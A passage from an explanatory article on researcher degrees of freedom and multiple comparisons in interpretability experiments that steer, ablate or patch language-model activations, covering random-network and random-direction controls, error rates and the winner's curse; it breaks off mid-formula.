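# Researcher degrees of freedom and multiple comparisons in interpretability intervention experiments

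## What does a researcher choose before reporting a successful intervention?

Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices a researcher can make in running, analysing and reporting a study. The multiple comparisons problem is that when someone tests many hypotheses, some will pass by chance even if all are false. Psychologists and statisticians developed much of the thinking on both, mostly for experiments on people. Both also apply to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers in this field often test an explanation with an intervention, which means deliberately changing the network's internal activity during a run and observing the effect on its output.

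A paper can report a successful intervention in one sentence, for example that turning up a "coffee" feature made the model talk about coffee. A researcher makes a dozen or so decisions before reporting that result. Most of them are reasonable, and the researcher can revisit nearly all of them after seeing the outputs.

### Activations, features and labels

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds a result to it. The numbers the model computes during a run are its activations, while its weights stay fixed after training. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token,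 appends it to the text and starts again. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

Single numbers in that vector seldom line up with single concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on a layer's activations to find more useful units. It rewrites the activation vector *h* as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

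*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, *fᵢ* is how active that feature is on the current token, and *b* is a constant. Training pushes most of the *fᵢ* to zero, so that a few features describe any one token. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses published SAEs whose dictionaries have 16,384, about 32,000 and 65,536 features per layer, and Anthropic's largest SAE for its Claude 3 Sonnet model had around 34 million. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of the activity, so other dictionaries are possible for the same layer.

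The features come without names, so a second language model usually reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short label. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, stress that such a label is based entirely on what activates the feature and carries no information about what the feature does to the output. Their title comes from a feature in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 labeled "references to coffee", which also responds to the first letters of "coffin". When they turned it down, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. The label is therefore a hypothesis that the intervention is supposed to test. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, complain that researchers in the field have commonly treated such hypotheses as if they had already been tested.

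### Three ways to intervene

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model writes:

*h* becomes *h* + *αv*

The vector *h* is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position. The steering vector *v* is the direction added to it. This is often an SAE feature's direction *dᵢ*, or the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of prompts. The steering coefficient *α* sets how strongly *v* is added, and a negative *α* reverses the direction.

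Ablation removes a feature or component from a model's computation. Researchers can ablate an SAE feature by subtracting its contribution, so that *h* becomes *h* − *fᵢdᵢ*. For a larger component, such as a whole layer's output, they replace it with zeros or an average value.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the researcher runs the model on "the capital of France is" and overwrites some of its activations with those from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the patched activations carried whatever differs between the two prompts, but not necessarily what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

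Ablation and patching also involve choices, such as what to replace an ablated activation with and which second prompt to copy activations from. Steering involves more choices than either, so it is a better example.

### One steering experiment, choice by choice

In May 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model steered to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to do the same with an open model and the Eiffel Tower. He described the work in unusual detail, including the disappointments, so the decisions he made are easy to see.

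Louapre used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and took features from a published set of SAEs that covered only seven of the model's 32 layers. He searched the labels on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, and found 19 candidates whose top-activating passages clearly referred to the Eiffel Tower. He discarded others that seemed to be about Paris, towers in general, or the letter "E". For the main experiment he picked feature 21576 in layer 15, because common wisdom holds that middle layers contain more abstract concepts and this was the only clear candidate there.

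Other teams choose their features differently. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) uses the 16 features with the largest published correlations with success on a benchmark. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) draws 300 features at random from each SAE. Teams also choose layers for different reasons. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), the researchers developed their method on layer 32 of a Gemma model because they expected steering to work well in the second half of the network.

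The researcher then chooses which token positions to steer. Louapre's code adds the vector at every token in the prompt and the answer. *CorrSteer* (2025) restricts steering to the positions from which the model generates new text, and cites earlier work that steered only the final token.

The steering coefficient gave Louapre the most trouble. On the prompt "Who are you?", a coefficient of 8 led the model to present itself as a large metal structure, and 11 produced repetitive gibberish. On a request for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 produced a clear mention of the Eiffel Tower. A researcher demonstrating the feature on only one prompt would have chosen 8 for the first and 11 for the second. Louapre therefore swept a range of coefficients over 50 prompts and took the best. Such sweeps are normal practice. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language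 model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) tried eight values from 1 to 100 before choosing 10, and *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, picks the highest-scoring factor separately for each method and concept.

A researcher also chooses between adding a feature and clamping it. Louapre clamps a feature by holding it at a fixed level regardless of the text. He found that this brought more of the Eiffel Tower into the output without reducing fluency, the opposite of what *AxBench* found with Gemma models. Ronge and colleagues use "clamping" to mean adding a multiple of the feature's own activity, so a coefficient of 2 in their experiments is not on the same scale as a coefficient of 8 in Louapre's.

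Louapre randomly split about 800 prompts from a standard collection of instructions into two halves, one for tuning and one for the final evaluation. He ran the sweep at temperature 1.0 (temperature sets how freely the model departs from its most probable next token). Later he lowered the temperature to 0.5 and added a penalty on repeated words, which improved fluency. The *AxBench* researchers had considered that penalty but declined to use it because it was unlike normal use of a model. Researchers also choose the number of generations per prompt. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used 12 for each of six prompts at each coefficient.

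Louapre had a large language model (LLM) grade each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it mentioned the concept, followed the instruction, and was fluent. The method of combining these grades decides the outcome. The unsteered model gets about 0 for the concept and close to 2 for the other two, an average of roughly 1.3. At the best coefficient in the sweep, the steered model got about 0.75 for the concept, 1.5 for following the instruction, and 1.0 for fluency, an average just under 1.1, so the plain average favors not steering at all. Following *AxBench*, Louapre used the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*), which falls to zero if any grade does. He also counted how often the word "eiffel" appeared, and that count correlated only moderately (0.45) with the LLM's concept grade.

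Louapre reported averages without setting a success threshold. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* counts steering as a success when an LLM judge scores the output 4 or more on a 1-to-5 scale, where 3 means no difference from the unsteered text.

Researchers choose when to stop experimenting, though this choice is easy to overlook. On 400 prompts, Louapre's steering with a single feature reached a harmonic mean of 0.44, compared with 1.67 when he simply told the model to mention the Eiffel Tower. He then tried clamping, followed by a repetition penalty, and then steering with two and eight features at once. He reported that the extra features helped only marginally. A researcher who liked the result at any of these stages could have stopped there.

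The researcher's last choice is which outputs to print. Ronge and colleagues show the prompt "My favorite drink is", which the unsteered model continues with margaritas and mojitos and the steered model with coffee. They say that this is one example per test, with more in an appendix. A printed pair is vivid, but it doesn't show how many prompts failed. In Louapre's sweep, some prompts gave good results at the same coefficient where others failed completely.

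### How many experiments were possible?

A modest menu, in which nearly every option comes from the work above, already gives a large number.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Feature, which also fixes the layer | Louapre's candidates in layers 11 to 23 | 8 |
| Token position | every token, generated tokens, final token | 3 |
| Coefficient | a sweep of eight values | 8 |
| Operation | add, clamp | 2 |
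| Sampling | temperature 1.0, or 0.5 with a repetition penalty | 2 |
| Metric | harmonic mean, concept grade, count of "eiffel" | 3 |
| Success threshold | lenient, strict | 2 |

The options in the first five rows combine to give 768 different sets of generated text. Each set can be read in six ways, so there are 4,608 possible experiments on one concept in one model, even without varying the prompts.

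The product is an upper limit. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multicurious*, a guide to this kind of counting, that options which are defensible one by one may not be defensible together. For example, a coefficient that suits adding may well make no sense for clamping. Many of the 4,608 results would also be very similar, since they share the same text. Still, the order of magnitude is realistic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) counted 18,480 specifications from seven analytic choices in circuit discovery (the search for the subnetwork behind a behaviour), allowing only settings that appear in published code.

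### The statistical vocabulary

A null hypothesis is the hypothesis that there is nothing of interest to find. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the simplest one is that adding the vector does not change how often the answers mention the tower. The p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result "significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. Louapre calculated that with 400 answers from each version of the model, a difference of about 14% of a standard deviation is enough to be significant.

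A false positive is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, and a single test at the 0.05 level has a 5% risk of one. Researchers commonly state the risk for a set of tests in two ways. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the set. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive. These rates can differ greatly. If a search flags 100 features and on average five are false positives, its FDR is about 5%, which many people would accept in a list of leads for further work, but its familywise error rate is close to 100% because almost every such search flags at least one false positive.

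All of this assumes that results vary partly by chance. That variation comes from outside the trained network, because the same prompt with the same intervention gives the same next-token probabilities every time, apart from rounding.

The prompts are a sample of those the researcher could have used. The model normally draws each token at random from its probabilities, so a second run gives a different answer. An LLM judge adds more noise, because it also generates text and because its scale is coarse. Louapre's harmonic mean, for example, can take only five values for a single answer. Even with 50 prompts at each coefficient, he found the resulting curve very noisy.

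Researchers can avoid some of these choices. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* takes the highest-scoring option from A to J as the model's answer, without random sampling or a judge, and computes confidence intervals by resampling the prompts. Mahale likewise notes that the random seed in his study only determines which prompts are included.

It matters whether a sample size counts completions or prompts. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* computes each rate from 36 completions, but they come from only three prompts. They can show fairly well how the model answers those three prompts, but they provide little evidence about how it would answer others.

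Mandl (2025), in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom in applications, methodological research, and teaching*, separates randomness in sampling and measurement from uncertainty about how to process and analyse the data. Using more prompts reduces the randomness but leaves the researcher with just as many processing and analysis choices.

### Scans, forking paths and selective reporting

The term "researcher degrees of freedom" comes from *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011). They simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect, in which a researcher could add a second outcome measure, collect ten more observations per group if the first test failed, control for gender, or drop one of three conditions. Each option alone raised the false-positive rate from 5% to between 7.7% and 12.6%, and all four together raised it to 60.7%. Researchers running steering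 experiments have at least three similar options: they can add a second metric, run an extra batch of prompts, or leave a coefficient out of the write-up.

These choices do damage in three ways that people often confuse. The plainest is an open scan, in which the researcher steers with every one of 16,384 features, or with eight coefficients, and looks for the ones that work. Everyone involved knows that there were many tests, as when Bennett and colleagues (2009) found statistically significant patterns in an MRI scan of a dead salmon.

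*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) takes its title from Borges and describes cases in which a researcher runs a single analysis but would have run another if the data had come out differently. These cases are harder to spot than an open scan of many analyses. Gelman and Loken write a test result as *T*(*y*; *φ*), where *y* is the data and *φ* is the set of analysis choices. If the researcher fixes *φ* beforehand, the p-value has its usual meaning. In an open scan, the researcher computes many tests and reports the best one, *T*(*y*; *φ*_best(*y*)). On a forking path, the researcher computes only one test, *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)), but the analysis choices still depend on the data.

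A researcher might steer a model once, with one feature and one coefficient, and get answers full of iron lattices and Parisian views that rarely contain the word "Eiffel". She reasonably scores them with an LLM judge, since a word count would miss the effect. Had the answers repeated "Eiffel" in broken sentences, she would have counted the word instead, also reasonably, since the judge would have penalized the broken sentences. She ran only one test and can truthfully deny that she searched for a significant result. But a p-value describes what would happen over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the choice of metric, and her procedure has two ways to succeed. The American Statistical Association has said that a valid conclusion from p-values requires knowing how many analyses the researchers conducted, and which. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just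 with p-values*, replied that one also needs to know what they would have done with other data, a standard that few methods sections could meet.

Gelman and Loken came to regret the terms "fishing", "p-hacking" and even "researcher degrees of freedom" because they suggest that researchers deliberately search for a result. Researchers who know they didn't do this then conclude that the problem doesn't apply to them.

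Mandl defines selective reporting as reporting only the most favourable or noteworthy result. Simmons and colleagues showed how misleading this can be with a real experiment on 20 students. Those who heard "When I'm Sixty-Four" turned out to be almost a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than those who heard another song (p = 0.040). Their first account of the experiment was true but left out the liberties they had taken to get that result. A scan need not involve selective reporting. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* gives success rates over its random draw of features, including failures, so readers can see how many features were tested. They can't work out that number when a paper shows only its best result.

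Gelman and Loken acknowledge that multiplicity matters little where real differences are large and measurements are precise, and some steering effects are very large. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, words from the target cluster appeared in one of 36 completions of unrelated prompts without steering, and in 32 of 36 at a coefficient of +500. Analytic choices alone could not produce a gap that large from noise. The vector clearly affected the model, though a large enough push along almost any direction would also affect it.

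## What counts as a false discovery when almost every intervention changes something?

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream, which changes the input to every later layer. The next-token probabilities stay exactly the same only if all the resulting changes cancel, so the simplest null hypothesis, that the intervention has no effect, is almost certainly false before anyone runs the experiment.

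If an intervention has any effect, a researcher with enough data can always reject the null hypothesis of no effect. Suppose a behaviour appears in 10% of a model's answers and steering with a vector raises this to 10.5%. With about 28,000 answers from each version of the model, that difference is significant at the 0.05 level. A researcher who reads the probabilities directly, without sampling any text, can see the change on a single prompt. Neither result is evidence that the vector represents the concept in its label.

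Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with functional MRI (fMRI), which measures activity in thousands of small volumes of brain tissue called voxels. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) think it unlikely that any part of the brain's grey matter has exactly zero response to a task. They add that a response below the significance threshold may still be nonzero, because failing to reject a null hypothesis does not confirm it. Likewise, steering a feature may have an effect even if a test on 20 prompts finds no significant one.

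Because almost every intervention changes something, "false discovery" has to mean a claim whose null hypothesis is true, not just an effect that doesn't exist. Researchers make several different claims from one steering result, each with its own null hypothesis.

### Four null hypotheses

| Null hypothesis | What rejecting it establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention makes no difference in the wider population of prompts | The effect is not an accident of the prompts in the test | Whether any push of that size would do the same |
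| The effect is no larger than under a matched random control (the same intervention with a random direction of equal size) | The direction matters as well as the size of the push | Whether other features would do as well, and whether the label is right |
| The effect is no larger than for features or circuits chosen at random | The chosen feature or circuit is unusual among its kind | Whether a few others are just as good, and what the chosen one represents |
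| The same analysis finds as much in a network with randomised weights | The finding depends on what the network learned in training | Whether this explanation of the learned behaviour is the correct one |

Suppose a researcher steers with a feature labeled "doubt" on 20 prompts, and the model expresses doubt in six of its answers, compared with 10% of answers without steering. If steering made no difference, six or more such answers would turn up about 1% of the time. She can reject the null hypothesis for a population of prompts, provided that she tested only this feature and that her 20 prompts are a fair sample of that population. If she wrote them all from one template, her result applies only to prompts from that template.

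Now suppose she tries random vectors of the same length and they produce five, six or seven doubtful answers each. The effect of her feature is still real, and it will probably replicate on new prompts. But her claim that this feature carries the concept of doubt is now unsupported, because the model seems to express doubt whenever something disturbs it. An engineer who only wants a more cautious model might not care, but anyone who wants to say what the feature means has to compare it with random vectors.

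### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. An analysis standard at the time found voxels whose activity significantly predicted the emotional situations, because it tested a great many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) retell the story in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* as a warning to their own field.

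The false positives in the salmon study came from a step in the analysis that researchers could fix, so the study was an argument for correction and did not show that fMRI is worthless. Some neuroscientists now worry more about the real effects that strict thresholds hide. In one group analysis that Taylor and colleagues present, the corrected map shows a single active region on the right side of the brain. When they draw the weaker responses faintly instead of hiding them, the map shows activity in many places, including a similar response on the left.

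In a paper first posted in December 2025, Méloux and colleagues made their own version of the dead salmon by giving BERT, an older language model, random weights, so that it had learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence, and looked for sentiment. Several principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment of sentences outside its training data better than chance.

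The salmon's active voxels were noise, so correcting for multiple comparisons removes them, but a random network does carry information about its input. It scrambles each word in a consistent way, so the average over a sentence still depends on its words, and a probe can learn that the scrambled form of "awful" goes with bad reviews. The probe has most likely found something true about the reviews, and no correction for the number of tests would remove it. But it would be wrong to infer that the network had computed the sentiment.

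Comparing the trained network with random ones does catch this mistake. In an appendix, Méloux and colleagues apply the same analysis to the trained network and to *B* copies with fresh random weights, and score each result, for example by the accuracy of the probe. Then

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (*B* + 1)

The first version of the paper used 20 copies. The smallest possible p-value was then 1/21, or 0.048, so the trained network had to beat every copy to pass at the 0.05 level. The revised version uses 100 copies, and the trained network still passes if up to four of them match it.

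Méloux and colleagues ran the test on three tasks. For sentiment, with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the gap widened in the later layers. For parts of speech, with 500 sentences, only the middle layers passed the test. They warn against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical information, because much of it is already available from the words themselves.

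The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small model, Pythia-160m. The random copies kept the trained token embeddings (each token's initial vector) and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% by the last random layer. The trained network's last layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, so the test can also confirm that a network has learned something.

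Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had already made this comparison for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, and they measured how well these labels predicted where the features were active. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, but in the smallest models the random networks scored lower. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores stayed close to chance.

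A label that fits a feature well is therefore weak evidence that the feature reflects anything the network learned. The features did differ in later layers, where those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens while those in the random networks still responded to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs capture nothing more in a trained network than in a random one.

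None of these experiments is an intervention, and it's hard to see how to run a steering experiment on a fully random network. Such a network produces gibberish with or without steering, so it has no behaviour whose rate could rise from 10%. The comparison can only cover the earlier steps of finding and labelling the features. Méloux and colleagues list milder versions that suit large models better, such as randomising a single block of the network or applying a random rotation to the residual stream at the layer under study. These need at most one run of the model. Each version destroys something different, so they want researchers to report which one they used.

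Causal abstraction methods, which rely on patching, look for a match between a network's activations and the steps of a human-written algorithm. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing methods can, in general, find such matches in random networks too.

### Random directions

For steering, a matched random control uses a vector of the same length as the real one, applied at the same layer and token positions with the same coefficient. If a researcher tries eight coefficients for her feature and keeps the best, she should do the same for each random vector, so that both get the same amount of searching. How the random vectors are drawn also matters, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. A vector drawn uniformly from all directions doesn't reflect this variation, so it may disturb the model less than a typical SAE feature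 would.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) came close to running this control for a kind of patching. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In one variant, the feature directions stayed fixed at random values while the rest of the SAE learned. In another, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

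They then used the SAEs to edit facts. Starting from "Paris is in France", they replaced some of the feature values at "Paris" with those from "Tokyo", using a trained mask to choose which ones. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it leaves the others alone. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74 at most settings, and those with fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. The SAEs with limited movement matched the ordinary ones and reached 0.78 in one setting. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that successful editing isn't enough to distinguish learned features from a large supply of random vectors.

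That conclusion is fair for the benchmark, but the raw scores understate the advantage of ordinary SAEs over fixed random directions. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 on the target fact and close to 1 on the others, so the effective baseline is about 0.5. Measured from that baseline, the fixed random directions gained roughly a third to a half as much as the ordinary SAEs, which suggests that learned directions do matter.

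The limit on movement is also looser than it sounds, and it left training plenty of room to change these directions. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers per token at this layer, and two random vectors with that many entries typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. A direction whose similarity to its starting point can fall to 0.8 can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to that starting point.

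### Random circuits and random sets of features

Well before the salmon paper, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six known circuits against explicit null hypotheses in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Two of the circuits were built into small models, and researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. Two of those four are in GPT-2 small. One completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", and the other completes a span of years with a later year. Of the two in tiny models, the induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the other predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code.

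The three strictest tests compare each circuit with an ideal one that performs as well as the whole model, is necessary for the task, and has no unnecessary connections. The two built-in circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed two, the Python circuit passed one, and the GPT-2 circuits passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the circuit for years, and about 20% of those in the "Mary" circuit, with little effect on how well either circuit reproduced the model's behaviour.

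In the first two of these tests, the null hypothesis is that a circuit meets the ideal, so it passes unless the data show a departure from the ideal. Passing is easier with less data, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real departure.

Their more flexible tests compare the published circuit with random ones. They built 100 random circuits of a given size by adding random paths from the model's input to its output, and tested whether the published circuit reproduced the model's behaviour more closely than at least 90% of such circuits would. To pass at the 0.05 level, the published circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100. The circuits from the tiny models beat random circuits that contained 30% of the model, and the GPT-2 circuits beat random circuits that contained 90% of it. So the circuits that failed every comparison with the ideal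 were still very far from random.

The choice of random circuits can also change the result. Shi and colleagues tested whether removing each discovered circuit did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. When the random circuits came only from outside the discovered circuit, removing any of the four published circuits did more damage. When they could come from anywhere in the model, removing the Python circuit no longer did more damage than removing a random one.

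They also found that, for the GPT-2 circuits, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This happened when they replaced the missing activations with those from a similar prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to evaluate it.

Liu, Wang and Zou (August 2026) made a similar comparison for steering in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. Many methods score every SAE feature by how differently it behaves on examples with and without the desired quality, then steer with the highest-scoring features together. Liu, Wang and Zou took the top 100 features for Gemma-2-2B, kept the first 50, and replaced the rest with 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150, repeating the draw 32 times. They measured how often each set made the model follow the text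 in its prompt over what it had learned in training, write more positively, or avoid toxic language. The success rates varied from draw to draw, and some of the random sets did better than the original top 100.

The formula for random networks applies here too. If *r* of the 32 random sets do at least as well as the chosen set, the p-value is (1 + *r*)/33. Even two such sets make it 0.09, so the researcher can't claim at the 0.05 level that her set is better than others from the same pool. She can still claim that steering works. Liu and colleagues tested four scoring methods on Gemma-2-2B, tuning the number of features for each, and all four raised the success rate for positive writing from about 39% to between 44% and 50%. But she shouldn't describe her 100 features as the ones that control sentiment in the model.

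A typical random set shares about 75 of its features with the original top 100, because half of the ranks from 50 to 150 fall within that top 100. The experiment therefore doesn't show how 100 features drawn from anywhere in the dictionary of about 65,000 would perform. The ranking does seem informative on average. In a separate comparison on toxic language, Liu and colleagues filled out a smaller core of features with random ones from the top of the ranking, and the success rate was about 1 to 5 percentage points lower than with the plain ranking.

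Liu and colleagues overstate their case when they take the winning random sets as direct evidence that better combinations exist. In their main experiments, success rates on this model typically varied by about one or two points between repeated runs. If all 33 sets were equally good, around half of the random ones would still beat the original by luck. To show that one of them really is better, they would need to retest it on fresh prompts.

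### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Méloux and colleagues argue that non-identifiability is a deeper problem for interpretability than uncorrected tests. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence could in principle single it out. They think the evidence can't do this for most common questions about networks, because several incompatible explanations fit it equally well.

Their example is a network small enough to understand completely. The input *X* is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, *A* and *B*, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. To find the circuit responsible, a researcher keeps some nodes, sets the others to 0, and checks whether the output still equals the input. It does whether she keeps only *A*, only *B*, or both. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out keeping both but leaves *A* and *B* tied, and because the two nodes are interchangeable,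 no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

Repeating this experiment would give her the same three answers, but two other interventions settle the matter. If she sets *A* to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, which rules out *B* alone because it would output 0. Setting *B* to 1 rules out *A* alone in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. Méloux and colleagues point out that when at least one candidate fits perfectly, adding new kinds of intervention can only shrink the list of perfect fits. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

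Real networks have this kind of redundancy. McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that removing a seemingly important component can leave the behaviour unchanged because other pathways also produce it. They called this the hydra effect. An ablation with no visible effect is therefore poor evidence that a component plays no part in the behaviour.

Chance findings are thus one way for an explanation to fail among several that Méloux and colleagues discuss, and the remedies differ:

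- Random comparisons and estimates of uncertainty guard against chance findings.
- In misspecification, none of the explanations under consideration fits well, as when a researcher tries only single directions for a concept that the network stores in some other way. She needs a wider range of candidates.
- In underspecification, many explanations fit the data at hand but disagree about new data. The usual remedy is to restrict the candidates, for example to simpler ones.
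- In overdetermination, several mechanisms are each enough to produce the behaviour, like *A* and *B*. This calls for more varied interventions.

Using held-out prompts and correcting for multiple tests address only the first of these problems or, at best, expose some cases of underspecification. In the two-node network, the claim that *A* alone is the circuit would still pass after any correction and on any number of new inputs. Méloux and colleagues therefore call the comparison with random networks a very low bar, and they want researchers to report all the explanations that fit, such as "either pathway is enough", rather than an arbitrary one.

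This problem affects claims about the size of an effect much less. Suppose a researcher claims only that adding a particular vector at a particular strength raises the rate of doubtful answers on one kind of prompt from 10% to 30%. Testing more prompts of that kind will improve her estimate of the increase, whatever mechanism is responsible.

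## How many false discoveries should a search through thousands of features produce?

A researcher who searches through many features can, by luck alone, reject the simplest null hypothesis, that steering makes no difference in the wider population of prompts. An invented case with no real effects makes it easiest to calculate how often this happens. Suppose the true rate at which a model's answers express doubt is 10%, and steering with any SAE feature leaves that rate unchanged. A researcher steers with each of 16,384 features in turn, collects one answer to each of 20 prompts, and counts the answers that express doubt.

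### Error rates for many tests

When its null hypothesis is true, a test at level *α* avoids a false positive with probability 1 − *α*. If *m* such tests are independent, they all avoid one with probability (1 − *α*)^*m*, so

familywise error rate = 1 − (1 − *α*)^*m*

With *α* = 0.05, this comes to 34% for eight tests (one for each coefficient in a typical sweep), 64% for 20 tests and 99% for 90.

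Steering tests are seldom independent, because the features are tested on the same prompts and neighbouring coefficients often produce similar text. Mandl likewise treats researcher degrees of freedom as a multiple testing problem in which the tests are often highly dependent.

Dependence between tests can make the formula very inaccurate. As an extreme case, suppose the model always expresses doubt on one prompt in ten and never on the rest, and the researcher turns off random sampling. Inert features then change nothing, so all 16,384 get the same count. About one in 89 random sets of 20 prompts contains six or more prompts on which the model expresses doubt. Every feature reaches six with such a set, and none does otherwise. The familywise error rate for a threshold of six is therefore 1.1%, although the formula gives almost exactly 100%. Whatever the dependence, the true rate lies between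 *α* and *mα*.

The expected number of false positives is more robust:

expected number of false positives = *m* × *α*

Dependence between tests makes false positives cluster in some scans but doesn't change their long-run average, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and each test of a true null hypothesis contributes *α*. In the extreme case, where all the tests give the same result, each scan produces either no false positives or 16,384, but the average is still 16,384 × 0.0113, or about 184.

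### A scan with nothing to find

The number of doubtful answers for an inert feature follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly *k* doubtful answers on 20 prompts is C(20, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(20−*k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts from 20. The chance of reaching a given threshold is the sum of these probabilities from the threshold up to 20.

The table also covers a larger search of 26 layers, with 16,384 features per layer and six coefficients per feature, for a total of 2,555,904 tests. The number of layers is realistic, since Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled features from SAEs of about this size on all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B.

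| Doubtful answers out of 20 | Chance for one inert feature | Expected number in 16,384 tests | Expected number in 2.56 million tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.043 | 707 | 110,000 |
| 6 or more | 0.0113 | 184 | 28,800 |
| 7 or more | 0.0024 | 39 | 6,100 |
| 8 or more | 0.00042 | 6.8 | 1,060 |
| 9 or more | 0.00006 | 0.98 | 153 |
| 10 or more | 0.000007 | 0.12 | 18 |
| 11 or more | 0.0000007 | 0.01 | 1.8 |

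Five doubtful answers out of 20 are significant at the usual 0.05 level, and 707 inert features would pass that threshold. If the threshold were six, three times the normal rate, 184 would still pass. About seven inert features would produce at least eight doubtful answers, and about one would produce at least nine. In the larger search, about two tests of interventions with no effect would produce doubtful answers more than half the time, at least 11 out of 20.

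These figures slightly understate the number of false discoveries, because almost any intervention disturbs a model a little. If every feature raised the rate of doubt from 10% to 11%, about 288 of the 16,384 would reach six, even though none of them had any particular connection to doubt.

A search produces far fewer false discoveries when the unsteered model almost never shows the target behaviour than when the behaviour is common. If the unsteered model expressed doubt in 1% of answers instead of 10%, the probability that an inert feature would yield at least six doubtful answers out of 20 would be about 0.00000003, and even the larger search would probably contain no such result.

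*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) describes the same danger for a researcher who checks 32,000 features for a correlation with sentiment. It adds that interventions give evidence about a feature's importance but don't solve the multiple testing problem when the researcher tries thousands of them.

### The winner's curse

A researcher who runs the smaller scan will naturally look at the best feature first. If the tests are independent, the best inert feature succeeds on exactly nine of 20 prompts in about half of all scans, on eight in 37%, and on ten or more in 11%. Its observed success rate is therefore typically 45%, which gives a p-value of 0.00006 if she treats it as the only feature she tested. On 20 new prompts, it would average two successes.

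This is the winner's curse: the best result in a search tends to overstate its true effect, because the search selects for lucky noise as well as for real effects. When *m* independent scores have the same true value and roughly bell-shaped noise, the highest lies about

√(2 ln *m*)

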